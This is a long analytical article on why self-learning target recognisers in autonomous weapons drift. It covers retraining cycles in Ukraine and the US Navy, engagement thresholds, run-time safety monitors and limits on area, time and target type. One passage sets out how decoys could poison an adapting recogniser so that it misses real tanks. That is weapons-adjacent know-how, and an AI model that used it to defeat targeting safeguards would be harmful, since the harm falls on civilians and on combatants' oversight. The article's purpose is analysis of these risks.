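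On a short mission, too little data may be the bigger problem. None of the five methods that Danilowski and colleagues tested worked well with 64 or fewer images. SHOT raised accuracy on noisy images from 26.9 to 37.1 per cent after 128 images and to about 74 per cent after 8,192. When the data mixed several kinds of damage, no method improved the model significantly, and SHOT made it worse. A drone that flies through smoke, shadow and glare in one sortie would collect such a mixture. The hypothetical search area with 2,020 objects might supply enough images for some improvement, but a stretch of empty road would not.

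### A boundary that moves

A toy case shows how errors feed on themselves when no true labels arrive. Suppose a weapon sorts vehicles by a single score, this time not limited to the range from 0 to 1. At launch, civilian vehicles average 0 and military ones 10, and the software puts the boundary at the midpoint, 5. Each object judged military moves the military average *m* one tenth of the way towards its own score *s*:

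new *m* = 0.9 *m* + 0.1 *s*

The drone now observes ten civilian trucks of an unfamiliar make, each scoring 6. The first is just above the boundary, so the software counts it as military. The military average drops from 10 to 9.6 and the boundary from 5 to 4.8. Each later truck lowers both further. After all ten, the average is 6 + 4 × 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 7.4, and the boundary is 3.7. The drone would now target a vehicle scoring 4, which it would not have done at launch.

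A frozen model would have misclassified the same ten trucks, but its boundary would have stayed at 5. In the learning weapon, each mistake lowers the boundary and makes further mistakes more likely. If ten civilian vehicles scoring 4 come next, the software will classify all of them as military too, and the boundary will drop to about 2.6.

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) analysed nearly the same rule mathematically in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*. In their version, both categories have a moving average, and each batch moves it by a set fraction, *α*. They start with a perfect classifier and make a share of its labels wrong. If that share is constant, the average moves only a limited distance. For example, if one in five objects labelled civilian is really military, the civilian average drifts a fifth of the way towards the military one and settles there. The classifier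 collapses fully, with one category absorbing everything, only if the share of errors keeps growing as the average drifts. The toy weapon risks this because its falling boundary lets in vehicles that it used to reject.

One remedy is for the weapon to learn only from confident predictions. If the toy weapon did not learn from objects within 2 points of the boundary, trucks scoring 6 would have no effect, but trucks scoring 8 still would. This works only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy, which it was not in the Air Force test that Defense One reported.

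Another common remedy uses two copies of the network. A "teacher" supplies the labels, a "student" trains on them, and the teacher's weights follow the student's very slowly:

new teacher = *β* × old teacher + (1 − *β*) × student

*β* is usually 0.999, so each update changes the teacher only slightly. But each update also multiplies the original weights' share in the teacher by *β*, so that share falls to 37 per cent after 1,000 updates and to less than 1 per cent after 5,000. By then, the teacher has absorbed the student's errors and returns them to the student as labels.

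Sójka and colleagues therefore tried never updating the teacher while the student kept learning. On the long run of ImageNet-C images, this raised the accuracy of a method called AdaContrast from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent, but lowered that of another method, CoTTA, which had adapted well without it, from 52.8 to 35.4 per cent. The fixed teacher prevented most collapses, but it also held back learning that was going well. Someone choosing between a fixed and an updated teacher before a mission would need to know how long the mission will last and how far conditions will change, and would have no labels during the mission to check whether the choice was right.

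### Order of events, deception and diverging copies

Learning can also improve the toy weapon's judgments, depending on which vehicles it meets first. Suppose the civilian average moves by the same rule whenever the software judges an object civilian, and the weapon meets the same twenty civilian vehicles, ten scoring 4 and ten trucks scoring 6. A frozen model with its boundary at 5 gets the ten trucks wrong in any order. If the learning weapon meets the trucks first, it gets all twenty vehicles wrong. If it meets the vehicles scoring 4 first, it correctly judges them civilian, which raises the civilian average to 2.6 and the boundary to 6.3. It then judges the trucks correctly too. It makes no mistakes on the twenty vehicles, but its boundary ends at about 7.4, so it would judge a military vehicle scoring 7 to be civilian.

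So the frozen model makes ten errors, and the learning model makes either none or twenty. Someone who knew exactly which vehicles were in the area could predict the frozen model's errors, but would also need to know the order of arrival to predict the learning model's.

Real networks are also sensitive to the order of their inputs. When Sójka and colleagues sorted the same images more strongly by category, so that similar objects arrived together, accuracy fell. Military vehicles often travel in convoys, which also group similar objects together. Lim and colleagues ran each test with several orders and speeds of change. On the easy streams, a recent method called REM was about 66 per cent accurate, plus or minus 0.3 points. On the hard streams, it averaged 11 per cent, plus or minus 9.9 points, while the frozen model was 14.8 per cent accurate, plus or minus 0.6 points.

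Bad input has longer-lasting effects on a weapon that learns. Mud on a lens makes a frozen model less accurate until the mud comes off, but a learning model may adjust to the mud and then perform poorly after rain washes the lens clean.

An enemy could exploit this. Suppose decoys have exaggerated features that give them a score of 15 in the original toy case. After the drone has encountered ten of them, the military average is about 13.3 and the boundary is 6.6, so a real tank scoring 6 would fall below the boundary and not be classified as military. An ordinary decoy protects a tank by attracting a strike that would otherwise hit it, but these decoys would continue to protect the tank after the drone had flown out of sight of them.

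Researchers disagree about how serious the risk is in practice. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that earlier studies found models that adapt during use to be vulnerable to poisoned data, but argues that those studies' assumptions may exaggerate the danger. In one study, the attacker could read the model's weights as they changed and see the harmless images in the same batch. In another, the attacker inserted all the poisoned data before adaptation began. An enemy would rarely have that much access to a drone in flight. To use the decoys in the toy case, an enemy needs only a rough idea of which features raise the score, though a real network's response would be much harder to steer.

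Two identical weapons can learn to classify the same object differently without any interference. One toy drone passes over the ten trucks, and its boundary moves from 5 to 3.7. An identical drone sees ten tanks scoring 10, and its boundary stays at 5. When both meet a vehicle scoring 4, the first treats it as a target and the second flies on.

The update rule is fixed arithmetic with no randomness, so an engineer with a complete recording of what each drone sensed could work out its boundary exactly, but only after the mission. Predicting the boundary beforehand would require predicting everything the drone will sense and in what order.

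There seem to be no published experiments that expose identical copies of a recogniser to different surroundings and then compare their answers object by object, so it is unknown how quickly the answers of real weapons would diverge. Average accuracy would not show this, because two copies that are each 80 per cent accurate could disagree on anything from none to 40 per cent of objects. The drones could stay identical by pooling their updates over a radio link, if jamming allowed it, but then ten trucks misjudged by one drone would move the boundary for all of them.

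## Freezing the model and retraining between missions

The toy drones drifted apart because each one learned alone, with nobody to correct its labels. The usual way to avoid this is to freeze the model during missions and retrain it at a base, where people can supply correct labels and test a new version before installing it on any weapon.

### The retraining cycle

Suppose snow has made the loitering munition's recogniser less accurate. Reconnaissance drones bring back images of the snow-covered area, and analysts mark which shapes are tanks and which are tractors or sheds. Engineers set some of the labelled images aside and train the model on the rest, usually starting from the existing weights. They then test the new and old versions on the images they set aside and on older images without snow. If the results are good enough, the responsible office approves the new version, and technicians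 load it onto every weapon of that type.

Retraining can also make a model forget some of what it learned, but engineers at a base can notice this before launch. Suppose the old version classifies 8,400 of 10,000 test images correctly and the new one 9,000. The new version may have corrected 750 of the old one's errors while misclassifying 150 images that the old one got right. Because the images have labels, the engineers can find those 150 and look at them. If most of them show ambulances, the engineers can add more pictures of ambulances and train again.

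*Endangered Alert* (2024) describes a civilian system that uses a similar cycle to detect threatened animals on and beside roads. A small computer in the field sends selected images, 1.5 per cent of those it recorded in the trial, to a larger model. The larger model labels them, the small model trains on those labels, and the updated version goes back into the field. The larger model is often inaccurate on rare species, so the researchers kept only its more confident labels. The selected images are mainly those in which the small model detected something, rightly or wrongly, so an animal that it missed will seldom become a training example. A weapon's own strike videos would have the same gap, because they don't show the tanks it flew past. Analysts would have to find those in other footage.

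Engineers also have to decide how much old data to keep. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes training on only the newest data from training on the full history. The newest data match current conditions, but a recogniser trained only on striped trucks may do badly when the enemy goes back to plain green ones.

### What version control secures

Version control means keeping a record of which software version each weapon carries and an intact copy of every earlier version. After a false engagement, investigators can run the recorded sensor data through the same version and should get the same score. Commanders can ground every weapon that carries that version or have technicians reload the previous one. Reloading it also brings back its weaknesses. For example, a unit that withdraws a faulty snow update returns to a recogniser that it knows performs poorly in snow.

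The record has to cover more than the weights. *SAR-RAG* (2026) proposes a recogniser for radar images that looks up similar examples in a reference library before it answers. Adding a vehicle to the library can change the answer even if the weights stay the same. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a recogniser that Draper, an American research laboratory, is developing to let non-technical users add or adjust target categories just before use. This would be much faster than retraining, but two units with identical weights could launch weapons with different target profiles, and testers might not have examined either profile.

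Ukrainian developers have given up some uniformity to gain accuracy. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they mostly start from free open-source models and retrain them on classified combat data, often for one sector of the front and one type of drone. CSIS adds that they prefer small models, which run on cheap chips and are quick to update. But each model needs its own tests, and if a unit moves to another sector with its old drones, those drones still run a model trained for the previous one.

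Freezing a model also doesn't make its outputs on unfamiliar input any easier to predict. In 2023, Russian crews laid tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. A frozen model will make this mistake every time, so testers can reproduce it easily, but only once someone has thought to test for tyres.

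It is not always desirable for a recogniser to cope with unfamiliar objects. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told the broadcaster RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses.

### What delay costs

Retraining takes time, and the enemy can keep changing while it happens. In an invented example, a newly trained recogniser is 90 per cent accurate and loses two percentage points a week as the enemy adapts. Retraining on current data restores it to 90 per cent. If an army retrains every 12 weeks and loads the new version at once, accuracy falls from 90 to 66 per cent before each update and averages 78. If it retrains every two weeks, accuracy never drops below 86 per cent and averages 88.

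If approval takes three weeks, a new version's training data are three weeks old by the time it reaches the weapons, so it starts at 84 per cent.

| Time between updates | Approval time | Accuracy just after an update | Accuracy just before the next | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | None | 90% | 66% | 78% |
| 2 weeks | None | 90% | 86% | 88% |
| 12 weeks | 3 weeks | 84% | 60% | 72% |
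| 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 84% | 80% | 82% |

If *P* is the number of weeks between updates and *L* is the number of weeks from collecting the data to loading the new version, the average is 90 − 2(*L* + *P*/2). Cutting a week from labelling, testing or approval therefore raises the average by two points, while shortening the time between updates by a week raises it by only one.

Approval recovers some of this loss by catching faulty versions. Suppose the army updates every two weeks, and a faulty version is only 50 per cent accurate until the next one replaces it. If one version in ten is faulty, skipping approval lowers accuracy by about 4 points on average, which is less than the 6 points lost through approval. Approval that catches every fault raises average accuracy only if more than roughly one version in six is faulty. But a missed tank and a struck ambulance count equally in average accuracy.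 An army that considers striking an ambulance the worse error has reason to accept the delay even when faults are rarer.

The average of 82 per cent also assumes that the approving office can examine two versions at once, since a new one arrives every two weeks and each takes three weeks to examine. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) simulated the opposite case, with a simple classifier that worked through a stream of data points and could not start retraining while an earlier retraining was in progress. When the delay was 520 steps and the planned interval was 500, every other update was dropped, leaving about 10 of the 20 planned. Under the same rule, the interval in the invented example would grow to four weeks and the average would fall to 80 per cent.

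Delay matters more when conditions change often. When the simulated conditions changed only once, lengthening the delay from 11 to 520 steps lowered the accuracy of scheduled retraining by less than one point, because the update was still correct when it arrived. When conditions switched back and forth every 1,000 steps, the same increase in delay lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. The invented example makes a harsh assumption by having accuracy decline steadily. This fits an enemy that responds to every improvement in the drones better than it fits one that repaints its trucks once.

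Dasari also compared a fixed schedule with retraining only when the error rate rose above a threshold. After a sudden change, accuracy was 70.3 per cent with the schedule and 61.8 per cent with the threshold. Both methods had a limited number of retrainings, and random fluctuations triggered most of the threshold method's before the change came. The classifier was far simpler than a target recogniser, so the percentages won't apply to one. But an army would probably find error thresholds even harder to use, since it doesn't know its recogniser's error rate until analysts have labelled the footage.

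### Updating drones in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine collects much of its training footage through DELTA, the armed forces' battle management system. Troops upload videos of their strikes, and specialists at Brave1, a government defence technology programme, verify them (Averre, 2026, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*). Units earn points towards new equipment for verified hits, which encourages them to send in footage. The defence ministry counted 257,264 drone hits in October 2026, up from about 105,800 in January. Avengers Labs, a training platform built by the team behind DELTA, holds around five million annotated images, most of them from DELTA. The government also introduced standard tags and categories for this data, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*.

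The zebra stripes on Russian trucks give some idea of how quickly Ukraine has to respond. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL in June 2026 that retraining would require thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint and Ukraine would have to retrain again. A truck with a swirling black-and-white pattern had already appeared. October's hits averaged about 8,300 a day, so if one in a hundred was on a striped truck, Ukraine would receive about 80 videos of them daily. Many frames in a video are nearly identical, but a few thousand useful images could plausibly arrive within a week or two. Labelling, testing and approval might then take longer than collection. The length of the full cycle for camera recognisers isn't public. A Brave1 spokesman said Ukraine was continuously adapting to new camouflage but would not discuss specifics.

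Some recognisers may need less retraining. The defence ministry says its system uses shape, surface texture and heat together to distinguish real equipment from decoys (Euromaidan Press, 2026). Repainting a truck does not change the heat from its engine. Terminal guidance needs even less retraining, since it only follows what the pilot has marked. This may be why, according to the Kyiv Independent, it could remain "fairly simple machine vision software for over a year".

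A large archive can still lack the images that matter most for avoiding false engagements. The categories that Ukrainian officials list for Avengers Labs include tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and several kinds of drone, all of them military. Strike videos mostly show what a pilot chose to hit. To learn what not to target, a recogniser also needs many labelled images of tractors, vans and ambulances, and it is unclear how many the archive has.

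Ukraine opened its data to more developers in 2026. In January, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) described the Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian companies train and check their algorithms. On 12 March, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukrainian companies and allied countries could train models on millions of drone videos and other battlefield data (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026, *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*). In June, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would use 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. Britain then became the first foreign country to gain access to Avengers Labs itself, with 12 of the 92 British companies that applied being accepted. Denmark signed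 a similar agreement on 18 November.

Outside developers submit their training code to a secure platform, which trains the model without giving them the footage, an official told UNITED24 Media. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine also anonymises the data and holds it back for a time to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The delay is sensible, but it adds to *L*. In the invented example, holding the data back for two weeks would lower accuracy by four points before anyone had trained or tested anything. British companies are therefore likely to get more help in building a good general recogniser than in keeping up with recent changes in paint.

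Less is publicly known about how long Russian updates take. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes engineers changing software quickly in response to feedback from the front, and companies with both civilian and military customers continuously retraining their models. It concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat, and that it has kept modifying how it uses the drone despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian analysts who examined captured V2Us found no communication parts that would let an operator control them. If the drone can't transmit video either, its developers never see the images its camera captured before impact, including those of any civilian vehicle it mistook for a target, and they would have to get their training images some other way.

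### Mine recognition in the US Navy

The best-documented update times come from the US Navy, which searches for mines with underwater drones. Machine-learning software distinguishes explosives from objects such as fish traps in the drones' sonar images. The drones only search, so they are not autonomous weapons, but their software also loses accuracy when conditions change. Officials told Bloomberg in 2024 that objects look different on sand than on rock or among debris, and that the bottom of the Red Sea doesn't look like the bottom off Hawaii.

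Doug Beck, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, said that updating the software on one type of drone used to take about six months (Taylor, 2024, *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*). Operators took the software out of the vehicle and mailed it to engineers, who updated it and sent it back. ExecutiveBiz reported that in autumn 2022 the unit hired five companies for Project AMMO, an effort to build tools for modifying, tracking and redeploying machine-learning models.

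In an exercise a year later, the new tools cut the update time by 97 per cent, to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. In April 2024, Beck said the process took one to two weeks and had taken six days in a recent exercise with Australian forces. Some of the time saved came from transmitting new models to the drones when they surfaced instead of lifting them out of the water.

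The published figures don't all measure the same thing. Domino Data Lab, one of the five companies, says that retraining fell from 12 months to six days and deployment from six months to six days. If one step follows the other, the whole update takes 12 days, and a report of "six days" may cover only half of it. In Stone (2026), *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino*, the company's chief operating officer describes a hypothetical case in which drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz "in a week rather than a year". The Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026.

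Even 12 days would be a large improvement on six months. With the invented decline of two points a week, a version that took six months to arrive would start at 38 per cent accuracy, and one that took 12 days would start at about 87. Public accounts of the project give much more detail about the speed of updates than about the accuracy of the updated models. A state might also want to spend longer examining a recogniser that triggers strikes than one that looks for mines. This difference could soon matter in practice, since Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that the project is expanding beyond mines, and Navy officials told Bloomberg that they were exploring the software's use for identifying enemy ships and planes.

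### Where retraining comes too late

A short-lived weapon loses almost no accuracy in flight against an enemy who adapts over weeks. If its recogniser loses two points of accuracy a week, it loses about 0.006 points during a half-hour flight. Nearly all the loss comes before launch, as the training data age. If the recogniser is updated every two weeks and each update takes three weeks to approve, it is on average 8 points below its best at launch. Perfect learning in flight could recover those points, but the weapon would have to learn within half an hour and without correct labels. Faster retraining and approval at the base would leave less for learning in flight to recover. With no approval delay, only 2 points would be left.

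Long missions are different, because an underwater drone that spends eight weeks out of contact would lose 16 points by the end. A ship or a surrounded unit that can neither send images nor receive new versions has the same problem, however quickly the engineers at the base work. Jamming alone is less serious for drones that start from a base, because a technician can load the update by cable before launch.

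Retraining between missions also can't respond to a change that begins and ends within one mission, such as a snow shower or a smokescreen. Engineers can prepare for some of these changes by including snow and smoke in the training data. They could also load several tested versions of the model, such as one for sandy seabeds and one for rocky ones, and have the operator choose before launch. The weapon would then run only a tested version, but this works only for conditions that someone expected.

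In Dasari's simulations, a classifier that adjusted itself after every data point was about 12 percentage points more accurate than one retrained on a schedule, both on artificial data and on records of network attacks, but only about 1 point more accurate on loan records. The classifier received the correct answer immediately after each prediction, which a weapon in combat would not. The 12-point gain is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. A weapon that learned from its own guesses could even perform worse than a frozen one, as the long tests of Tent showed.

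An intermediate option is to retrain the model on the drone's own computer. *Legilimens* (2025) describes a system for mobile devices that starts each retraining from the original base model, so earlier adjustments don't accumulate in the weights. On an hour of drone video, accuracy levelled off after fairly few images while training time kept rising, which suggests that brief retraining gives most of the benefit. A weapon that used this method would still be learning after activation, with no analyst to check the labels and no test before the next strike.

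## Limits on when, where and at what the weapon may fire

An army can restrict how it uses a recogniser without waiting for engineers to retrain it. It can raise the engagement threshold, shrink the area of operation, shorten the mission, narrow the list of targets or have a person approve each strike, none of which changes the network's weights.

### Raising the engagement threshold

In the hypothetical area with 20 military vehicles and 2,000 other objects, suppose a stricter threshold lowers the share of targets the weapon recognises from 90 to 70 per cent and the share of other objects it mistakes for targets from 1 to 0.1 per cent. The weapon then selects 14 military vehicles and 2 other objects, instead of 18 and 20. It misses four more targets but makes 18 fewer wrong selections, and the share of selections that are wrong falls from 53 to 12.5 per cent.

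Whether a real recogniser offers such a favourable trade-off depends on how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies classifiers that abstain when their confidence is too low, much as a weapon holds fire below its engagement threshold. Coverage is the share of cases such a classifier answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually raises the accuracy of the remaining answers. The accuracy–coverage curve plots accuracy against coverage for every threshold.

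The best possible curve can be calculated from the recogniser's overall accuracy. Suppose a recogniser classifies 80 of 100 images correctly. If every correct answer had a higher score than every wrong one, the right threshold would let it answer 80 images without a mistake. To answer 90, it would have to include 10 wrong answers, so its accuracy would be 80/90, or about 89 per cent. Real recognisers fall somewhere between this best case and one where the scores have nothing to do with correctness. In the second case, accuracy would stay at about 80 per cent at every threshold, and a stricter threshold would only make the recogniser answer less often.

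Developers often recalibrate scores so that, for example, 90 per cent of the answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. A commander then knows what a score means, but Rabanser and Papernot show that recalibration does little to improve abstention. Most methods change the scores but not their order, so a tractor that scored higher than a tank still does. In their tests on small photographs in 100 categories, the largest improvement came from averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks, which does change the order. Five networks need about five times as much computing, which is a burden for a small drone.

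The same stricter threshold for firing can be sensible for an attacking drone, where holding fire may let a vehicle escape, but dangerous for a gun defending a ship, where holding fire may let a missile hit the ship.

### Why confidence misleads in unfamiliar conditions

Abstention works worst when conditions have changed, which is when a commander needs it most. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on the damaged images of CIFAR-10-C and on cancer-detection images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. As the damage grew more severe, the accuracy–coverage curve fell further below the best possible one. Confident answers were wrong more often, as in the Air Force test.

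Suppose that after the snow, the stricter threshold lets through 40 per cent of the military vehicles and 1 per cent of the other objects. The weapon then selects 8 military vehicles and 20 other objects. A commander who chose the threshold in clear weather would expect only 2 wrong selections and could not tell from the scores that the number had risen.

Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar input, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. The software gives each image an unfamiliarity score, and the weapon holds fire if the score is too high. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes the usual measure of such a detector, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and at 0.95 the detector still ranks one pair in twenty in the wrong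 order.

A snow-covered tank and a snow-covered tractor may both be unfamiliar, so a weapon that is good at detecting unfamiliar objects might hold fire on everything after the first snowfall. Yet it may not flag an inflatable tank, because it can look familiar. Theory also points to a trade-off between accuracy and how often the software answers. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), no method can guarantee accuracy under arbitrary changes in conditions unless it assumes something about the changes or may abstain. If it may abstain, the guarantee covers only the answers it gives, and it may give few in very different conditions.

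Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to recognise 40 models of civilian vehicle in radar images. The training data showed all 40 from a radar looking down at 15 degrees, but only 30 of them at 60 degrees as well. When Shaya tested the network at 60 degrees on the ten missing models, it identified 9 per cent of the images correctly and labelled 89.5 per cent as one of the other 30 models. A network trained without any 60-degree images did better, at 22.4 per cent. The first network had apparently learned to label any steep view as one of the 30 models it had been trained on at that angle. It was 69 per cent accurate on those 30, so testing only those models would not have revealed the problem.

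Shaya proposes a rule based on the angle of the radar, which is always known, instead of the network's confidence. Software can work out how far that angle is from the nearest training angle for each candidate vehicle, and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. An autonomous weapon would have to hold fire instead. Shaya did not test this rule or report confidence scores, so a confidence threshold might have caught some of the errors. But a threshold on angle, unlike one on confidence, would let a commander know before launch from which angles the weapon may fire. It would also exclude many of the worst cases. In a related experiment, average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away.

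### Monitors that hand over control

A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks a running system and transfers control to a simple backup if the learned software is about to break a limit. Engineers call this arrangement Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup only has to keep the system safe and be simple enough for engineers to verify, so it need not match the learned software's abilities.

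*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents an example from Collins Aerospace in which a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft by finding the runway's centre line in camera images. Monitors estimate the aircraft's position by other means, including satellite navigation and motion sensors, and make it slow down or stop if it is likely to leave the runway. The aircraft slows down first because this shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. For the demonstration, Cofer's team deliberately used a network trained only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

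The most detailed flight results come from a modified F-16 fighter, the X-62 VISTA. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested monitoring software on it over five flights in September 2024, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. The software keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn now. If the turn would leave plenty of room, the pilot has full control. As the room shrinks, the software blends more of the turn into the pilot's commands.

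The monitor completed all 14 tests. In one, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between the two. In others, the pilot tried to roll towards forbidden airspace, and the aircraft stayed out of it. The only violations were of the limit on g-forces, which the aircraft exceeded by fractions of a g because its controls respond with a slight delay. A weapon with such a monitor would need a margin between the limit set in the software and the limit it must not exceed.

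Other published tests are thinner on results:

- The X-62's older safety system monitors more than 200 limits, The Air Current reports, and it remained in place when AI flew the aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base says that the safety pilots on board never had to disengage the AI.
- In April 2026, AI on the X-62 used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target, and a parallel programme tested rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Kohler (2026), in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no figures for either.
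- Ancel (2024) describes NASA flights in which onboard software detected hazards and ordered manoeuvres in response.
- *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) covers monitors on NASA drones that warned of dangerous changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. A mathematical proof established that the monitors' code was correct, but they could only warn and did not take control.

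None of these monitors judged whether an object was a legitimate target, and a simple program probably could not. It can compare an aircraft's position with a boundary, but it has no similar way to check whether a patch of pixels is an ambulance. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) observes that some recognition tasks, such as finding pedestrians in camera images, can only be done with machine learning. Prototype vehicles in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) switch to conventional, non-AI perception when a monitor detects unfamiliar objects. But a weapon must identify an object before striking it, whereas a car can brake for an obstacle without knowing what it is.

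A monitor on a weapon is best suited to enforcing the mission parameters. It can block a strike that is outside the permitted area, after the permitted time or beyond the permitted number of strikes. The backup action can be as simple as breaking off the dive. How much this protects civilians depends on the parameters the commander has chosen.

### Area, time and number of strikes

A rough formula shows what area and time limits achieve:

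expected false engagements = encounter rate × area × time × false acceptance rate

The encounter rate is the number of non-targets that the recogniser scores per square kilometre per hour. Suppose this rate is 2 and the recogniser wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the non-targets it scores. A mission over 5 square kilometres for half an hour then involves an average of 5 encounters and 0.05 false engagements, or one false engagement for every twenty missions. A mission over 50 square kilometres for four hours involves an average of 400 encounters and 4 false engagements. With the same software, ten times the area and eight times the duration lead to 80 times as many expected false engagements.

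| Area | Duration | Non-targets encountered | False engagements at 1% | False engagements at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km² | 30 minutes | 5 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 25 km² | 30 minutes | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 50 km² | 30 minutes | 50 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 50 km² | 4 hours | 400 | 4 | 12 |

The figures greater than 1 apply only to a weapon that can strike repeatedly or to a group of munitions, because a drone that destroys itself on impact can make only one false engagement.

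These limits help even if nobody knows how accurate the recogniser is. In the smallest mission, a recogniser that accepted every object would make 5 false engagements on average. A commander can estimate that worst case by counting traffic, without knowing anything about the network. Neither a threshold nor an unfamiliarity check offers this predictability.

The commander still has to estimate the encounter rate for the whole mission, and a column of refugees could multiply it within minutes. A shorter mission leaves less time for this. The ICRC holds that when users activate the weapon, they must assess whether every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. It argues that they can do this only under strict limits.

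The formula gives an average, but a frozen model repeats its mistakes, so false engagements tend to come in clusters. Most missions may have none, while one that passes a dealer's yard full of tractors the model misclassifies hits several. A cap on the number of strikes protects against this, because a weapon limited to two strikes can make at most two false engagements.

Terrain is another reason to restrict the area. Shaya trained a network on radar images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil. It was 96.8 per cent accurate on other images from the same places, but only 22.8 per cent accurate around factories, in a city and in woodland. Blanking out the surroundings in both training and test images raised accuracy in the new places to 30.8 per cent, so the network had partly relied on the background. On an older collection of images of ten military vehicles, a network trained with the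 vehicle blanked out still identified the correct vehicle 73 per cent of the time. A recogniser's test results are therefore most likely to hold if commanders use the weapon only on the kinds of terrain where engineers collected its training data.

Smaller areas and shorter missions also reduce the number of real targets the weapon encounters. If military and civilian vehicles are evenly mixed, halving the area halves both correct and false engagements, so the proportion that are false stays the same. Using the weapon where there are fewer civilians lowers that proportion. If civilians have left the 50 square kilometres and the encounter rate drops to 0.02, the four-hour mission involves 4 encounters and 0.04 false engagements. That is slightly fewer than in the smallest mission above, which had normal traffic.

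### Types of target and present practice

A limit on target types can lower the false acceptance rate, since some targets are much easier to tell apart from civilian objects than others. According to the ICRC, a weapon that reacts to the signature of an enemy submarine is less likely to strike a merchant ship, but one that targets utility trucks soldiers have taken over may well strike the same kind of truck carrying fleeing civilians.

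The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from civilian objects that become military through their use. A tank is very likely to remain a legitimate target until the end of the mission. A requisitioned truck stops being a legitimate target when it no longer carries soldiers, but its shape and heat may look the same as before.

A rule that allowed only targets that are military by nature would heavily restrict campaigns against supply lines. A Hornet choosing its own targets could attack an armoured personnel carrier but not a civilian-pattern truck full of shells. A better recogniser wouldn't remove this restriction if nothing in the image shows what the truck is carrying. The crew would have to use other intelligence and pick such targets itself.

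According to the ICRC, armed forces already combine several of these limits. They typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. For example, the operator can cancel or suspend an attack by a ship's close-in gun or by an active protection system, which shoots down rockets and missiles aimed at a vehicle. RSIS (2025), a research institute in Singapore, suggests that air defences at military bases that automatically strike incoming missiles, rockets or mortar rounds could also count as autonomous weapons. Mines are the big exception, since armies have used them with far fewer restrictions.

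In the formula, a ship's gun has a small area and a very low encounter rate, because almost no civilian object approaches a warship at the speed of a missile. The gun can therefore be fairly predictable even if its recogniser is mediocre. The ICRC describes these limits only in general terms and gives no settings for particular systems. It also warns that loitering munitions and a wider range of targets are weakening the limits. A loitering munition over farmland may have the same false acceptance rate as the ship's gun and still make many more false engagements.

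### How long a person needs to confirm a target

A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and is detected 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds, but the operator has less time than that to decide. Suppose the software needs 3 seconds to establish the missile's track, and the gun has to open fire when the missile is 2 kilometres away, about 13 seconds after detection. The operator then has about 10 seconds to decide, or about two and a half seconds per missile if four arrive together. A single missile at 900 metres a second would leave less than 2 seconds.

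There seem to be no public measurements of how quickly air-defence crews confirm targets, so the nearest evidence comes from other visual tasks. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites earlier studies in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. Without time pressure, the average participant took 5 to 6 seconds. In one study, accuracy was close to 90 per cent when the pictures were visible for 2 seconds or longer, and about 60 per cent at 0.2 seconds. On that evidence, a crew could confirm one missile as a target in 10 seconds, but four would probably be too many.

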